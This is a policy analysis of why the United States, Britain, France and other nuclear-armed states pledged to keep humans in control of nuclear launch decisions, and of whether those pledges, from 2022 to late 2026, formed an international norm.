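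Automating the launch decision has little value partly because some nuclear forces would survive a first strike. McGuire argues that waiting for the president would mean "a very stressful few minutes" for the United States, and that the country has planned extensively for an attack that kills its leaders. In his view, taking people out of the decision would add a lot of risk for very little benefit.

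The Soviet Union does not fit this explanation well. It also had missile submarines, yet it built Perimeter to get a launch order out after an attack on Moscow. Secure weapons were evidently not enough to reassure leaders who feared that nobody would be left to give the order. Survivability can explain the restraint only if it covers the leadership and its communications as well as the weapons.

### Presidents who gave the authority away

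American presidents gave generals the authority to launch nuclear weapons, a practice called predelegation. A leader who guarded that authority for its own sake would have been as unwilling to give it to a general as to a computer. *NSC 5602/1, Basic National Security Policy*, a 1956 policy paper (reproduced by Wellerstein, 2020), allowed for authorisation "given in advance" and left the decision to the president.

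President Eisenhower first let commanders use nuclear weapons to defend American airspace, then approved broader instructions in 1959, which Burr (2001) describes in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*. Top commanders, including the head of Strategic Air Command, could respond with nuclear weapons to a major attack, nuclear or conventional, if they had no time to consult the president or could not reach him. If Soviet-led forces had overrun American troops in West Germany with tanks and artillery, the American commander in Europe could have replied with nuclear weapons.

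Eisenhower worked hard to limit the authority he was delegating. He tightened the wording so that nobody would assume it "through accident or misinformation", and he wanted only six or seven commanders to read the instructions. According to a National Security Archive briefing on related documents, commanders could act without consulting the president only against military targets, such as incoming bombers, in the upper atmosphere or on the high seas. Before responding to other attacks, they had to "make every effort" to reach him.

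Presidents Kennedy and Johnson kept these arrangements. Until October 1968, the standing orders for a president's death or disappearance during an attack were close to a dead hand system run by people. Burr (2012), in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*, reports that they called for a full nuclear strike on both the Soviet Union and China, whichever country had attacked and even if the attack was conventional or accidental. Johnson's advisers unanimously recommended letting commanders choose a limited response against the country responsible, and answering a conventional attack with conventional weapons. Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, told Johnson about the old orders, "This was dangerous." Johnson approved the changes the next day. It is not publicly known whether any predelegation survives.

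Presidents were willing to let others decide when to launch, and for a time they also fixed the response in advance. But they did not let a machine determine whether the conditions for launch had been met. In most accounts of Perimeter, Soviet leaders also kept machines from taking the last step, which they left to officers in a bunker. Both governments may have trusted people more than machines on principle, but the false alarms given by computers of the time would have been enough reason to rely on people.

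Some leaders share launch authority even in normal times. According to Wellerstein, the French president and a senior officer reportedly each hold half of the codes that unlock the weapons. In Russia, the president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff are each thought to carry a briefcase for authorising a strike, and at least two of them have to agree.

A narrower version of the explanation is more convincing. *Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges 2026) argues that commanders readily accept safeguards that keep others from taking over their forces, but resist those that restrict their own orders. A promise to keep machines from launching nuclear weapons leaves the president's power intact. Proposals to restrict that power have fared worse, and the president still has sole authority to order a launch. In 1972, Representative Ron Dellums introduced a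 bill to require Congress's approval for the first use of nuclear weapons, and a 2017 bill would have required a declaration of war that expressly authorised first use.

But a leader's wish to keep control over launches favours human control only if the leader trusts subordinates to carry out orders. Otherwise, the leader may prefer a machine. McGuire thinks Russia has its dead hand because its leaders do not trust their own people to use the weapons, while American leaders are confident that officers would obey. The commission had worried about leaders who trust machines more than subordinates.

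### Commanders and contractors

In October 2024, General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), said that AI would improve the command's decisions but that "we must never allow artificial intelligence to make those decisions for us". According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss* (2024), he also wanted research into "emergent and unexpected behaviors" and into how one AI model's errors might affect other systems. One would expect this from a commander who values predictability.

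However, Cotton was speaking two years after the promise became policy, and a serving general was unlikely to contradict it. Statements made before the promise are better evidence. Admiral Crowe told the missile-defence programme in 1987 that human control was a firm military requirement, and General Rand said in 2016 that he liked having a man in the loop, particularly in nuclear bombers. Both wanted a person involved, though neither was discussing a machine that orders a nuclear launch.

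Predictability can also mean certainty that the weapons will fire when they should. Wellerstein notes that military commanders have sometimes resisted codes and locks on nuclear weapons because an enemy might think these made retaliation less certain. A commander with that worry could see advantages in a machine that does not hesitate. Officers also favor a looser standard for human involvement than the one in the American promise. The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* reports that Air Force and Space Force officials want humans "in or at least on the loop".

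No company or armed service is known to have lobbied for an automated launch system. CNAS notes that a weapon already in service may have advocates inside the bureaucracy that a new one lacks. Lowther and McGiffin both taught at Air Force institutions, but the Air Force did not take up their idea. Even without AI, nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) has few advocates. A specialist on a podcast, quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine, called it "largely invisible" because equipment such as underground cables isn't displayed at air shows.

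Companies can make money from modernising NC3 by selling software for warning, communications and data analysis, without selling a machine that launches missiles. The lack of a lobby for such a machine may result from its low military value rather than being a separate cause of the weak resistance, since a contractor has little reason to promote a product that its only customer finds strange.

### Films, near-misses and polls

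Anyone who discusses automated launch can assume the audience knows the films about it. When headlines and social media posts suggested that Cotton wanted AI to decide on nuclear war, he responded by referring to *WarGames*, the 1983 film in which a computer called WOPR controls the American arsenal. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *STRATCOM Boss* (2024), he said in November 2024 that STRATCOM had no WOPR and never would.

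Polls show broad support for human control of weapons, but their questions did not cover nuclear launch. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports a Morning Consult survey of 1,976 American adults, taken on February 25, 2026. In it, 79% said a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force, as did 81% of both Democrats and Republicans. While 21% wanted the country to develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons, 49% wanted it to research them without deploying them.

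American opposition to autonomous weapons depends partly on what other countries do. Gallup found that 48% of Americans opposed developing them and 39% favoured it, but 53% favoured it if other countries developed them first. It would be useful to know whether support for human control of nuclear launch would fall in the same way if Russia or China automated their launch decisions.

There is little sign that public fear moved the governments in 2022. Hardly anyone noticed the promises, and McGuire says many policy circles were not thinking seriously about the risk at the time. In Schwartz and Horowitz's British experiments, automation made the public, but not members of parliament, think a mistaken launch was more likely.

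Films may have had a less direct effect, by making the idea of letting a computer launch nuclear weapons sound ridiculous. Officials could then reject it without having studied the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. This would help explain why almost nobody defended automated launch and why the promise seemed unimportant to the people who approved it. But nobody has tested this explanation, and the officials might have reacted the same way without having seen any films.

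### Where the objections start

McGuire calls it "profoundly wrong" to describe the American position as "no AI in NC3". He expects AI throughout the system and thinks it will greatly improve warning and detection. Only the decision to use the weapons must stay with the president. Cotton also wanted AI to help give the president options within minutes instead of hours, and the promise allowed both uses.

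CNAS gives a similar reason for the success of the ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently. Armies may still use lasers that dazzle an enemy temporarily, which can achieve much of the same military effect. Similarly, a military that leaves the launch decision to a human can still use AI to speed up most of the work around it. Shanahan describes automated launch authority as "relatively easy to proscribe" and finds AI's less visible influences on intelligence and advice harder to deal with.

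If this explanation is right, officials should be less comfortable with proposals that go further, and they are. McGuire says that the Defense Department is reluctant to draw red lines beyond the decision to use nuclear weapons, and he finds this reasonable. Vaddi imagines a future president approving a single attack option, after which autonomous systems already in the region find and strike the targets without further approval. No American nuclear weapon works like that today. McGuire still judges limits by how much military value the country would give up, but he would accept a rule against fully autonomous nuclear weapons for the foreseeable future because they might add too little to be worth the risk.

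The joint paper and the American review both require human involvement in actions critical to *informing* a launch decision. That could considerably restrict the use of AI in warning and decision support, yet nobody is known to have objected, probably because the governments never defined "critical" and existing practice already met the requirement as they understood it.

Objections did appear when members of the US Congress tried to turn the policy into law. In June 2023, James Johnson, a lecturer in strategic studies, described them to a House of Lords committee, whose Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) records the session. The American bill would have denied funds for launching nuclear weapons with an automated system that lacked "meaningful human control". Johnson thought it largely codified the 2022 promise. Yet he listed three arguments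 against it:

- It would weaken deterrence by getting in the way of efforts to process data faster.
- It would leave the president less time, because AI could speed up the information needed for a decision.
- It would remove an incentive for Russia and China to negotiate, since they would no longer have to worry about American nuclear systems using AI.

The first two arguments are about decision support, which the bill as Johnson described it did not ban. They make sense only if "meaningful human control" might later restrict the software that informs the president. The third is more serious, and Johnson found it persuasive, but it too depends on the assumption that the bill would keep all AI out of American nuclear systems. So the opponents were mostly defending uses of AI that the 2022 promise did not restrict, and few of them would have had reason to oppose that promise.

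Verification would be a further obstacle. Christopher King of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs told the same committee that binding agreements were increasingly difficult to reach, and that there were justified concerns that one on AI and NC3 could not be verified or enforced. He still wanted the nuclear states to negotiate, because even a political agreement would reduce risk. CNAS points out that a state could quickly change its software after an inspection. Inspectors would also learn about weaknesses in a government's most secret systems. The 2022 promises required none of this, so the lack of opposition to them does not show how the same governments would react to inspections.

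CNAS found that whether a limit was legally binding had made little difference to its success, and that fear of an enemy responding in kind mattered much more. It counts a limit as successful only if it changes what states do. The 2022 promises cannot yet be counted as successful by that standard, because none of the three governments is known to have been planning an automated launch.

### Which explanations can be told apart

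The strongest evidence comes from comparing this promise with limits that the same officials resisted. The United States would not rule out first use or autonomous weapons, both of which it saw as useful, and opponents of the bill on automated launch objected largely to its possible effects on decision support. The promise was narrow and required officials to give up little, which explains this pattern well. Familiar films and cautious commanders are weaker explanations, since people have also seen plenty of films about killer robots, and officers also worry about unpredictable conventional weapons.

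It is much harder to say why the three governments saw so little value in automated launch. They had survivable forces, leaders who trusted their officers, and no industry selling automated launch, and any one of these could have been enough. The Soviet Union differed at least in its fear of losing its leaders, and it built something closer to automation. But that is a single case, and McGuire's explanation, that the leaders distrusted their own people, fits about as well.

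Submarines may eventually provide a better test of whether survivable forces were the main reason for American restraint. McGuire thinks that nobody can count on hiding such large vessels even for the next five to ten years, because of what AI will be able to detect in sensor data. Vaddi does not think the oceans are close to becoming transparent, but says that even a 10% increase in the risk to submarines might change how the United States deploys its nuclear forces. If submarines do become more vulnerable and American officials still see no use for an automated launch, then their restraint had some other main reason.

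## Did the pledges of 2022 establish a norm?

By December 2026, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states had said publicly, in varying terms, that humans must control their nuclear weapons or the decision to use them. Israel and North Korea are not known to have done so. Apart from an ambiguous North Korean law, no government has claimed a right to let a machine order a launch. This amounts to a weak norm that humans make the final decision, weak because no state is known to have given up anything it wanted to follow it. The United States, Britain and France also promised in 2022 to keep humans involved in *informing* the decision, but that commitment has spread much less.

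### What would count as a norm

A norm is a shared expectation about proper conduct that states invoke, and whose breach needs an excuse. Four things would suggest that the promises of 2022 had become one:

- Many states endorse the promise. This is the easiest test to pass. A country without nuclear weapons gives up nothing by signing, so it matters more who signs than how many do.
- Rivals and later governments repeat it. Until they do, it may be no more than the policy of the people who happened to be in office.
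- It enters law or procedure, so that officials have to work out what it requires of them.
- A state that breaks it pays a price, or at least has to explain itself.

The last test would be the most convincing, but nobody outside a government can easily see whether it has automated a launch.

### 2023: a clause disappears and a bill stalls

In February 2023, at a summit on military AI in The Hague, the United States presented a political declaration on the responsible use of the technology. It contained 12 proposals, according to the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say*. One repeated the 2022 joint paper's sentence about human control and involvement in actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions, but addressed it to all states. The summit also produced a broader and vaguer call to action, which China signed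 along with the United States, France and Britain. The organisers had not invited Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine.

The United States then revised its declaration and removed the sentence on nuclear weapons. In November, more than 40 other countries joined it in endorsing the new version. American officials may have dropped the sentence to attract more signatures. Most of the endorsers had no nuclear weapons, and some may have been reluctant to sign a text that treats nuclear use as an ordinary sovereign decision.

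In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, Depp and Scharre (2024) called the endorsements a success that the United States could build on to reach a nuclear agreement. But the text that governments endorsed did not include the nuclear promise, so their endorsements are poor evidence that they would support such an agreement.

Members of Congress from both parties tried to turn the promise into law in April 2023. Their bill, the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act, would have denied funds for automated launches. Depp and Scharre saw an advantage in a law, because a future administration willing to take more risks could not overturn it without Congress. They suggested the 1987 law on missile defence as a model. Congress never passed the bill, which lapsed when the session ended in January 2025.

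Depp and Scharre also wanted the Pentagon to say what its own promise meant in practice, such as whether an officer could simply pass on an algorithm's recommendation to attack or would first have to understand the data and reach a judgment. They asked the United States to explicitly reject dead hands and nuclear-armed drones designed to return to base. The Pentagon is not known to have answered these requests in public.

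### 2024: Seoul, Lima and an American law

By the spring of 2024, American officials were already calling the promise a norm. *U.S. Wants China to Pledge It Won't Let AI Control Nuclear Weapons* reports that Paul Dean, an arms control official at the State Department, told journalists it was "an extremely important norm of responsible behavior" and that the United States would welcome similar statements from China and Russia. Only three allies had made the promise at that point. Dean was trying to create a norm by saying it already existed, which is a common way for norms to begin.

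In September the second summit in the series that began in The Hague, held in South Korea, ended with a "Blueprint for Action", which about 60 countries endorsed. The blueprint brought back the sentence missing from the American declaration. According to the Arms Control Association, it called human control and involvement "especially crucial" for nuclear weapons and then repeated the rest of the sentence from the joint paper. Pakistan endorsed the blueprint and is the only nuclear-armed state outside the original three known to have accepted the full wording. China attended the summit but did not endorse the text.

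Two months later, on November 16, President Biden and President Xi met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". There had been rumours of such an agreement before their meeting the previous year. The Lima statement was the first written acceptance of the principle by a rival of the three allies, and it is the best single piece of evidence that the promise had spread beyond them. But China accepted only the part about the decision, and the statement does not cover the warning and options presented to a president or the transmission of the order.

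Congress next declared, in section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, that it is US policy that AI should not weaken an existing principle, under which carrying out a president's decision on nuclear weapons requires "positive human actions". One advantage over the 2022 promises is that the section names AI. Another is that "positive human actions" seems to mean that somebody has to act before the order is carried out, so a supervisor who merely fails to press a stop button would not be enough. The joint paper leaves open whether such a supervisor would be enough.

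Section 1638 is narrower in other respects. The principle it states covers carrying out the president's decision but not informing it, and doesn't clearly require the president to decide at the time. The section states a policy but, unlike the failed bill and the 1987 law, does not cut off funds. Still, it makes quietly dropping the principle harder for a president.

### Why no nuclear-armed state voted for human control

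In July 2025 Mexico began consulting other governments on a UN resolution about AI in nuclear command, control and communications. The General Assembly adopted it on December 1 as resolution 80/23, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the nine opponents: the United States, Britain, France, Russia, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

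The three governments that had promised human control in 2022 voted against a resolution demanding it. In France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered for all three, they objected that the draft did "not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI. They then repeated their "long-standing commitment" to human control and involvement, using the joint paper's wording.

*Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, a 2025 UN General Assembly resolution, does not ban AI from nuclear command. It demands human control and oversight of nuclear command systems "including those that integrate artificial intelligence technology", which implies that some will. Its one paragraph on opportunities is mostly about verifying disarmament and does not mention better early warning. Switzerland voted in favour but thought the text could have said more about how AI might reduce the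 risk of nuclear war. Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities.

But the resolution would also have asked more of the nuclear powers than their own promises did:

- They would have accepted human control and oversight of the whole command system. The joint paper covers only actions "critical" to informing and executing a decision.
- They would have had to publish policies "affirming and operationalizing" this control, and therefore to explain how it works.
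- The Assembly urged them to inform other states voluntarily about these measures, as far as national security allowed.

General Assembly resolutions are not legally binding, but the vote fits the earlier explanation for why the 2022 promises met so little resistance. The three governments willingly repeated a commitment they had written and could interpret for themselves, but they were unwilling to accept wording that others could ask them to explain.

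*Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, from RSIS, a research school in Singapore, draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same vote. It argues that the nuclear powers would not have bothered to oppose a text that could not bind them unless they thought it could create expectations about their behaviour. This is plausible, but the vote alone can't confirm it, since a government might also vote no because it dislikes the sponsors' wider disarmament agenda or doesn't want to discuss its command system at all.

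Other governments disagreed about what the resolution had achieved. Australia told the committee handling the draft that the text sent "an important demand signal" about human control and supported the commitments that nuclear powers had already made. Egypt also voted in favour, but according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), its delegate regretted that Mexico had made the draft much less ambitious in order to win over the nuclear powers, who had rejected it anyway.

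The Assembly put the subject on the agenda of its next session, which began in the autumn of 2026. It is unclear whether the Assembly has voted on the subject again.

### Russia's objection to undefined terms

Russia gave the most developed argument against the resolution. Its delegate told the committee that the proposal was premature because states had no shared definition of AI or of human control, so any commitment would be speculative and open to different interpretations (UN Transcripts, *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting*, 2025). Russia also thought it a mistake to separate AI in nuclear command from the wider strategic balance, and wanted the discussion held mainly among nuclear-armed states.

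Russia had made a similar point about military AI in general in a comment to the UN in December 2024. It accepted human control over weapons with AI as "an important constraint", but opposed the use in international agreements of terms such as "meaningful human control" and "context-appropriate human control and judgement", because international law does not define them. According to the Arms Control Association, it also rejected "predictability", "reliability" and "explainability" for the same reason.

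Russia is right about the definitions. The three allies never explained which actions are "critical", and it is unclear whether a leader who picks from a machine's list of options has "meaningful" control. If one government thinks "meaningful" control requires a person to check the raw sensor data and another thinks a person's formal approval is enough, both can sign the same pledge, and each may later accuse the other of breaking it.

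However, the lack of agreed definitions is a reason to negotiate them, and the resolution called for work on "common understandings". Russia also uses undefined terms. In its national report to the 2026 NPT Review Conference, it stated that "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons", with strict oversight by the country's highest military and political leaders, but it did not explain what makes a role decisive.

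Russia seems mainly to want to avoid being judged by terms that other governments can interpret. If it were worried only about vagueness, it would avoid vague words in its own statements too. Its own wording would probably allow Perimeter, whichever account of that system is correct. Even if Perimeter launches by itself once activated, Russia could argue that switching it on was the human judgment.

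### 2025 and 2026: who repeated the promise

In a November 2025 white paper on arms control, China called it essential that "human beings take the ultimate responsibility" and that all relevant weapons systems remain under human control "to prevent unauthorized actions". This covers more weapons than the 2024 statement with Biden, but it is looser, because someone can be responsible for a machine's decision without having made it. A launch by a machine that the leadership had deliberately put in charge would also not obviously be unauthorised.

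India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva in February 2026 that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". India had abstained on the General Assembly resolution less than three months earlier. Ballawar (2026), in *Human Control and India’s Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI*, finds the same basic conviction in both the statement and the resolution. If so, India accepted the principle but did not want to endorse it in the form of that resolution.

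Pakistan went further in a submission to the UN, supporting "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" and urging all nuclear-armed states to endorse the same principle. But it too abstained on the resolution. According to RSIS, it argued that the text overlooked the risks of AI outside NC3 and differences in how nuclear-armed states manage these systems and what they disclose about them.

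The American promise has survived a change of president, even though the Trump administration was turning against international rules on AI. In 2025, the United States voted against a general resolution on military AI after supporting a similar one the year before (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). It objected to "creating a global governance regime" for the technology. Yet that autumn the same administration joined Britain and France in repeating the joint paper's sentence. Britain had also changed its governing party since 2022.

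In May 2026 the administration repeated the promise again, in slightly different words, in its national report for the NPT Review Conference. In 2022 the United States had promised a human in the loop "for all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions. The 2026 report promises one "for informing and executing" them. Most likely somebody shortened the sentence without intending to change the policy, which would suggest that nobody was relying on the word "critical" to decide anything. Taken literally, the new version could be stricter, since it would require a person for everything that informs the president, not just the critical parts. That would include the work of software that has merged sensor data for decades, which the administration can hardly have meant to give up. The new version could also be weaker, because one person somewhere in the process might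 be enough.

France's report referred to the 2022 commitment under a heading on control of nuclear weapons and the decision to use them. Counting Russia's statement about a decisive human role, three of the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the treaty used their reports to affirm some version of the principle. The conference does not seem to have adopted the principle as a common commitment. The Arms Control Association's survey, last reviewed in July 2026, mentions no such decision and found no active talks among the major nuclear-armed states on how to put the principle into practice.

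### An agreement nobody wrote down

The most recent development is the hardest to assess. In September 2026, President Trump and President Xi agreed to set up a channel on AI safety and, according to the White House, to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). After they met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC on November 20 that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, Reuters, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

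In *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, Faisal (2026) also quotes Bessent as saying that superintelligence "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". A nuclear launch is a major military action, so the agreement as Bessent described it would cover one. It would also extend to conventional war, which the 2024 statement did not. But "involved" is weaker than "control", and the agreement would leave room for autonomous weapons in smaller actions.

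Voice of America noted that no written statement released after the talks mentioned the agreement. The Chinese account does support part of it, saying that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as quoted in *The AI arms race has a new front* (Catherine Thorbecke, December 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

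A written agreement is useful even when it isn't binding. The General Assembly could quote the Biden–Xi sentence a year later and urge other states to make similar declarations, because both governments had agreed on the words. The Shenzhen agreement has no agreed wording to quote, so if the two governments ever disagree about what they settled, each can give its own version. The agreement does show that a second American president was willing to discuss human control with Xi, and that his administration wanted credit for it.

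### Whose words spread?

Shared wording can help to trace influence. Two governments may reach the idea of human control independently, but they are unlikely to both write "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" unless one has read the other's text. The table lists each nuclear-armed state's vote on resolution 80/23 and its clearest public statement about its policy.

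| State | Human role and what it covers | Includes informing the decision? | Vote in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A human "in the loop" for informing and executing the president's decisions (2026) | Yes | Against |
| Britain | The joint paper's wording (2022, repeated 2025) | Yes | Against |
| France | The joint paper's wording (2022, repeated 2025) | Yes | Against |
| Pakistan | The joint paper's wording, through the Seoul blueprint (2024) | Yes | Abstained |
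| China | "Human control" over the decision to use nuclear weapons (2024) | No | Abstained |
| India | "Human control" over decisions regarding nuclear weapons (2026) | No | Abstained |
| Russia | A "decisive role" for human involvement and judgment (2026) | Unclear | Against |
| Israel | No known statement | No | Against |
| North Korea | No known statement | No | Against |

The sentence from the three allies' joint paper reappeared in the American declaration of February 2023 and in the Seoul blueprint. In resolution 80/23, the General Assembly took note of the sentence as a French and British policy and credited the United States only with its statement with China. The sentence hardly appears outside these texts. China, India and Russia each use their own wording, and the only idea all seven share is that a human has the decisive role.

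The joint paper therefore influenced diplomats who were drafting texts on military AI, mostly in meetings where the three allies were present. Its influence on rivals is harder to establish. China's 2024 statement followed about two years of American requests, so the allies' example probably influenced China, although China insisted on a simpler sentence. There is no comparable evidence for Russia or India.

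### Israel and North Korea

Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, so it could hardly announce who would decide to use them. Its vote against the resolution is weak evidence of how it would make that decision. It also voted against the general resolution on military AI that year.

North Korea cast the same two votes. In the committee debate on October 30, both countries' delegates explained their positions on other nuclear drafts but did not mention this one.

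North Korea's public policy is closer to a dead hand than any other state's. In September 2022, less than two months after the date of the joint paper, it adopted a law that provides for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an enemy attack endangers the command system for its nuclear forces. This most likely means that officers, rather than a machine, have standing orders to fire if the leader is killed or cut off, as American commanders had under Eisenhower. But the law doesn't specify who or what would determine that the command system was in danger. North Korea also has a small arsenal and a leader who fears a strike aimed at him personally, both reasons a state might find automation useful. It is a likely test of whether the norm can constrain a state that wants to break it, but so far no pledge covers North Korea.

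### A norm, or a description of current practice?

A sceptic can explain most of this record without assuming a norm exists. The three allies said in 2022, and again in 2025, that their promise matched long-standing policy. China, India and Russia may also have been describing how they already make these decisions. None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for a resolution that would have required them to do more than describe their existing practice. On this view, the statements have changed nothing, and a government would stop making them as soon as it saw some use in an automated launch.

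The idea that states were only describing old habits explains the content of their statements better than the timing. Depp and Scharre call the American and British texts of 2022 the first official policies on AI in nuclear command and control. Within four years, five other nuclear-armed states had made or joined statements of some kind. Part of the reason for the timing is surely that AI improved very quickly in those years and many people were asking about it. That weakens the case for crediting the 2022 pledges in particular. It weakens the case for a norm less, because governments that feel obliged to answer a question publicly, and all give roughly the same answer, already share an expectation about proper conduct.

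The behaviour of reluctant governments is better evidence of a norm. The Trump administration opposed global rules on AI but kept this promise. Russia rejected the language of human control but still offered its own version, when it could have said nothing or defended a right to automate launch decisions.

Rivals and later governments have repeated the promise about the launch decision itself, and one country has put it into law. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) see "modest progress" towards agreement among nuclear-armed states, which seems about right.

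It would be a stretch to say the same about AI that informs the decision. Four states have accepted wording that covers it, but none has published what that wording requires, and section 1638 leaves this use out. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command described AI and machine learning as "now integral" to its mission, because they help to analyse and interpret large streams of data. Daryl Kimball quoted the remark that July, in the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), as a reason to worry about human oversight. The remark is compatible with the American promise on almost any reading of "critical", so it isn't evidence of a breach, but it suggests that the promise has not slowed the command's adoption of AI.

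No state is known to have broken the norm, so none is known to have been punished for doing so. Perimeter is the most obvious possible violation, but too little is public about how it works now to judge. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence wanted an international campaign to condemn Russia and China if they refused to promise human control. Both have since made some kind of statement, which removes the grounds for that campaign, but neither has had to show that its systems match what it said.
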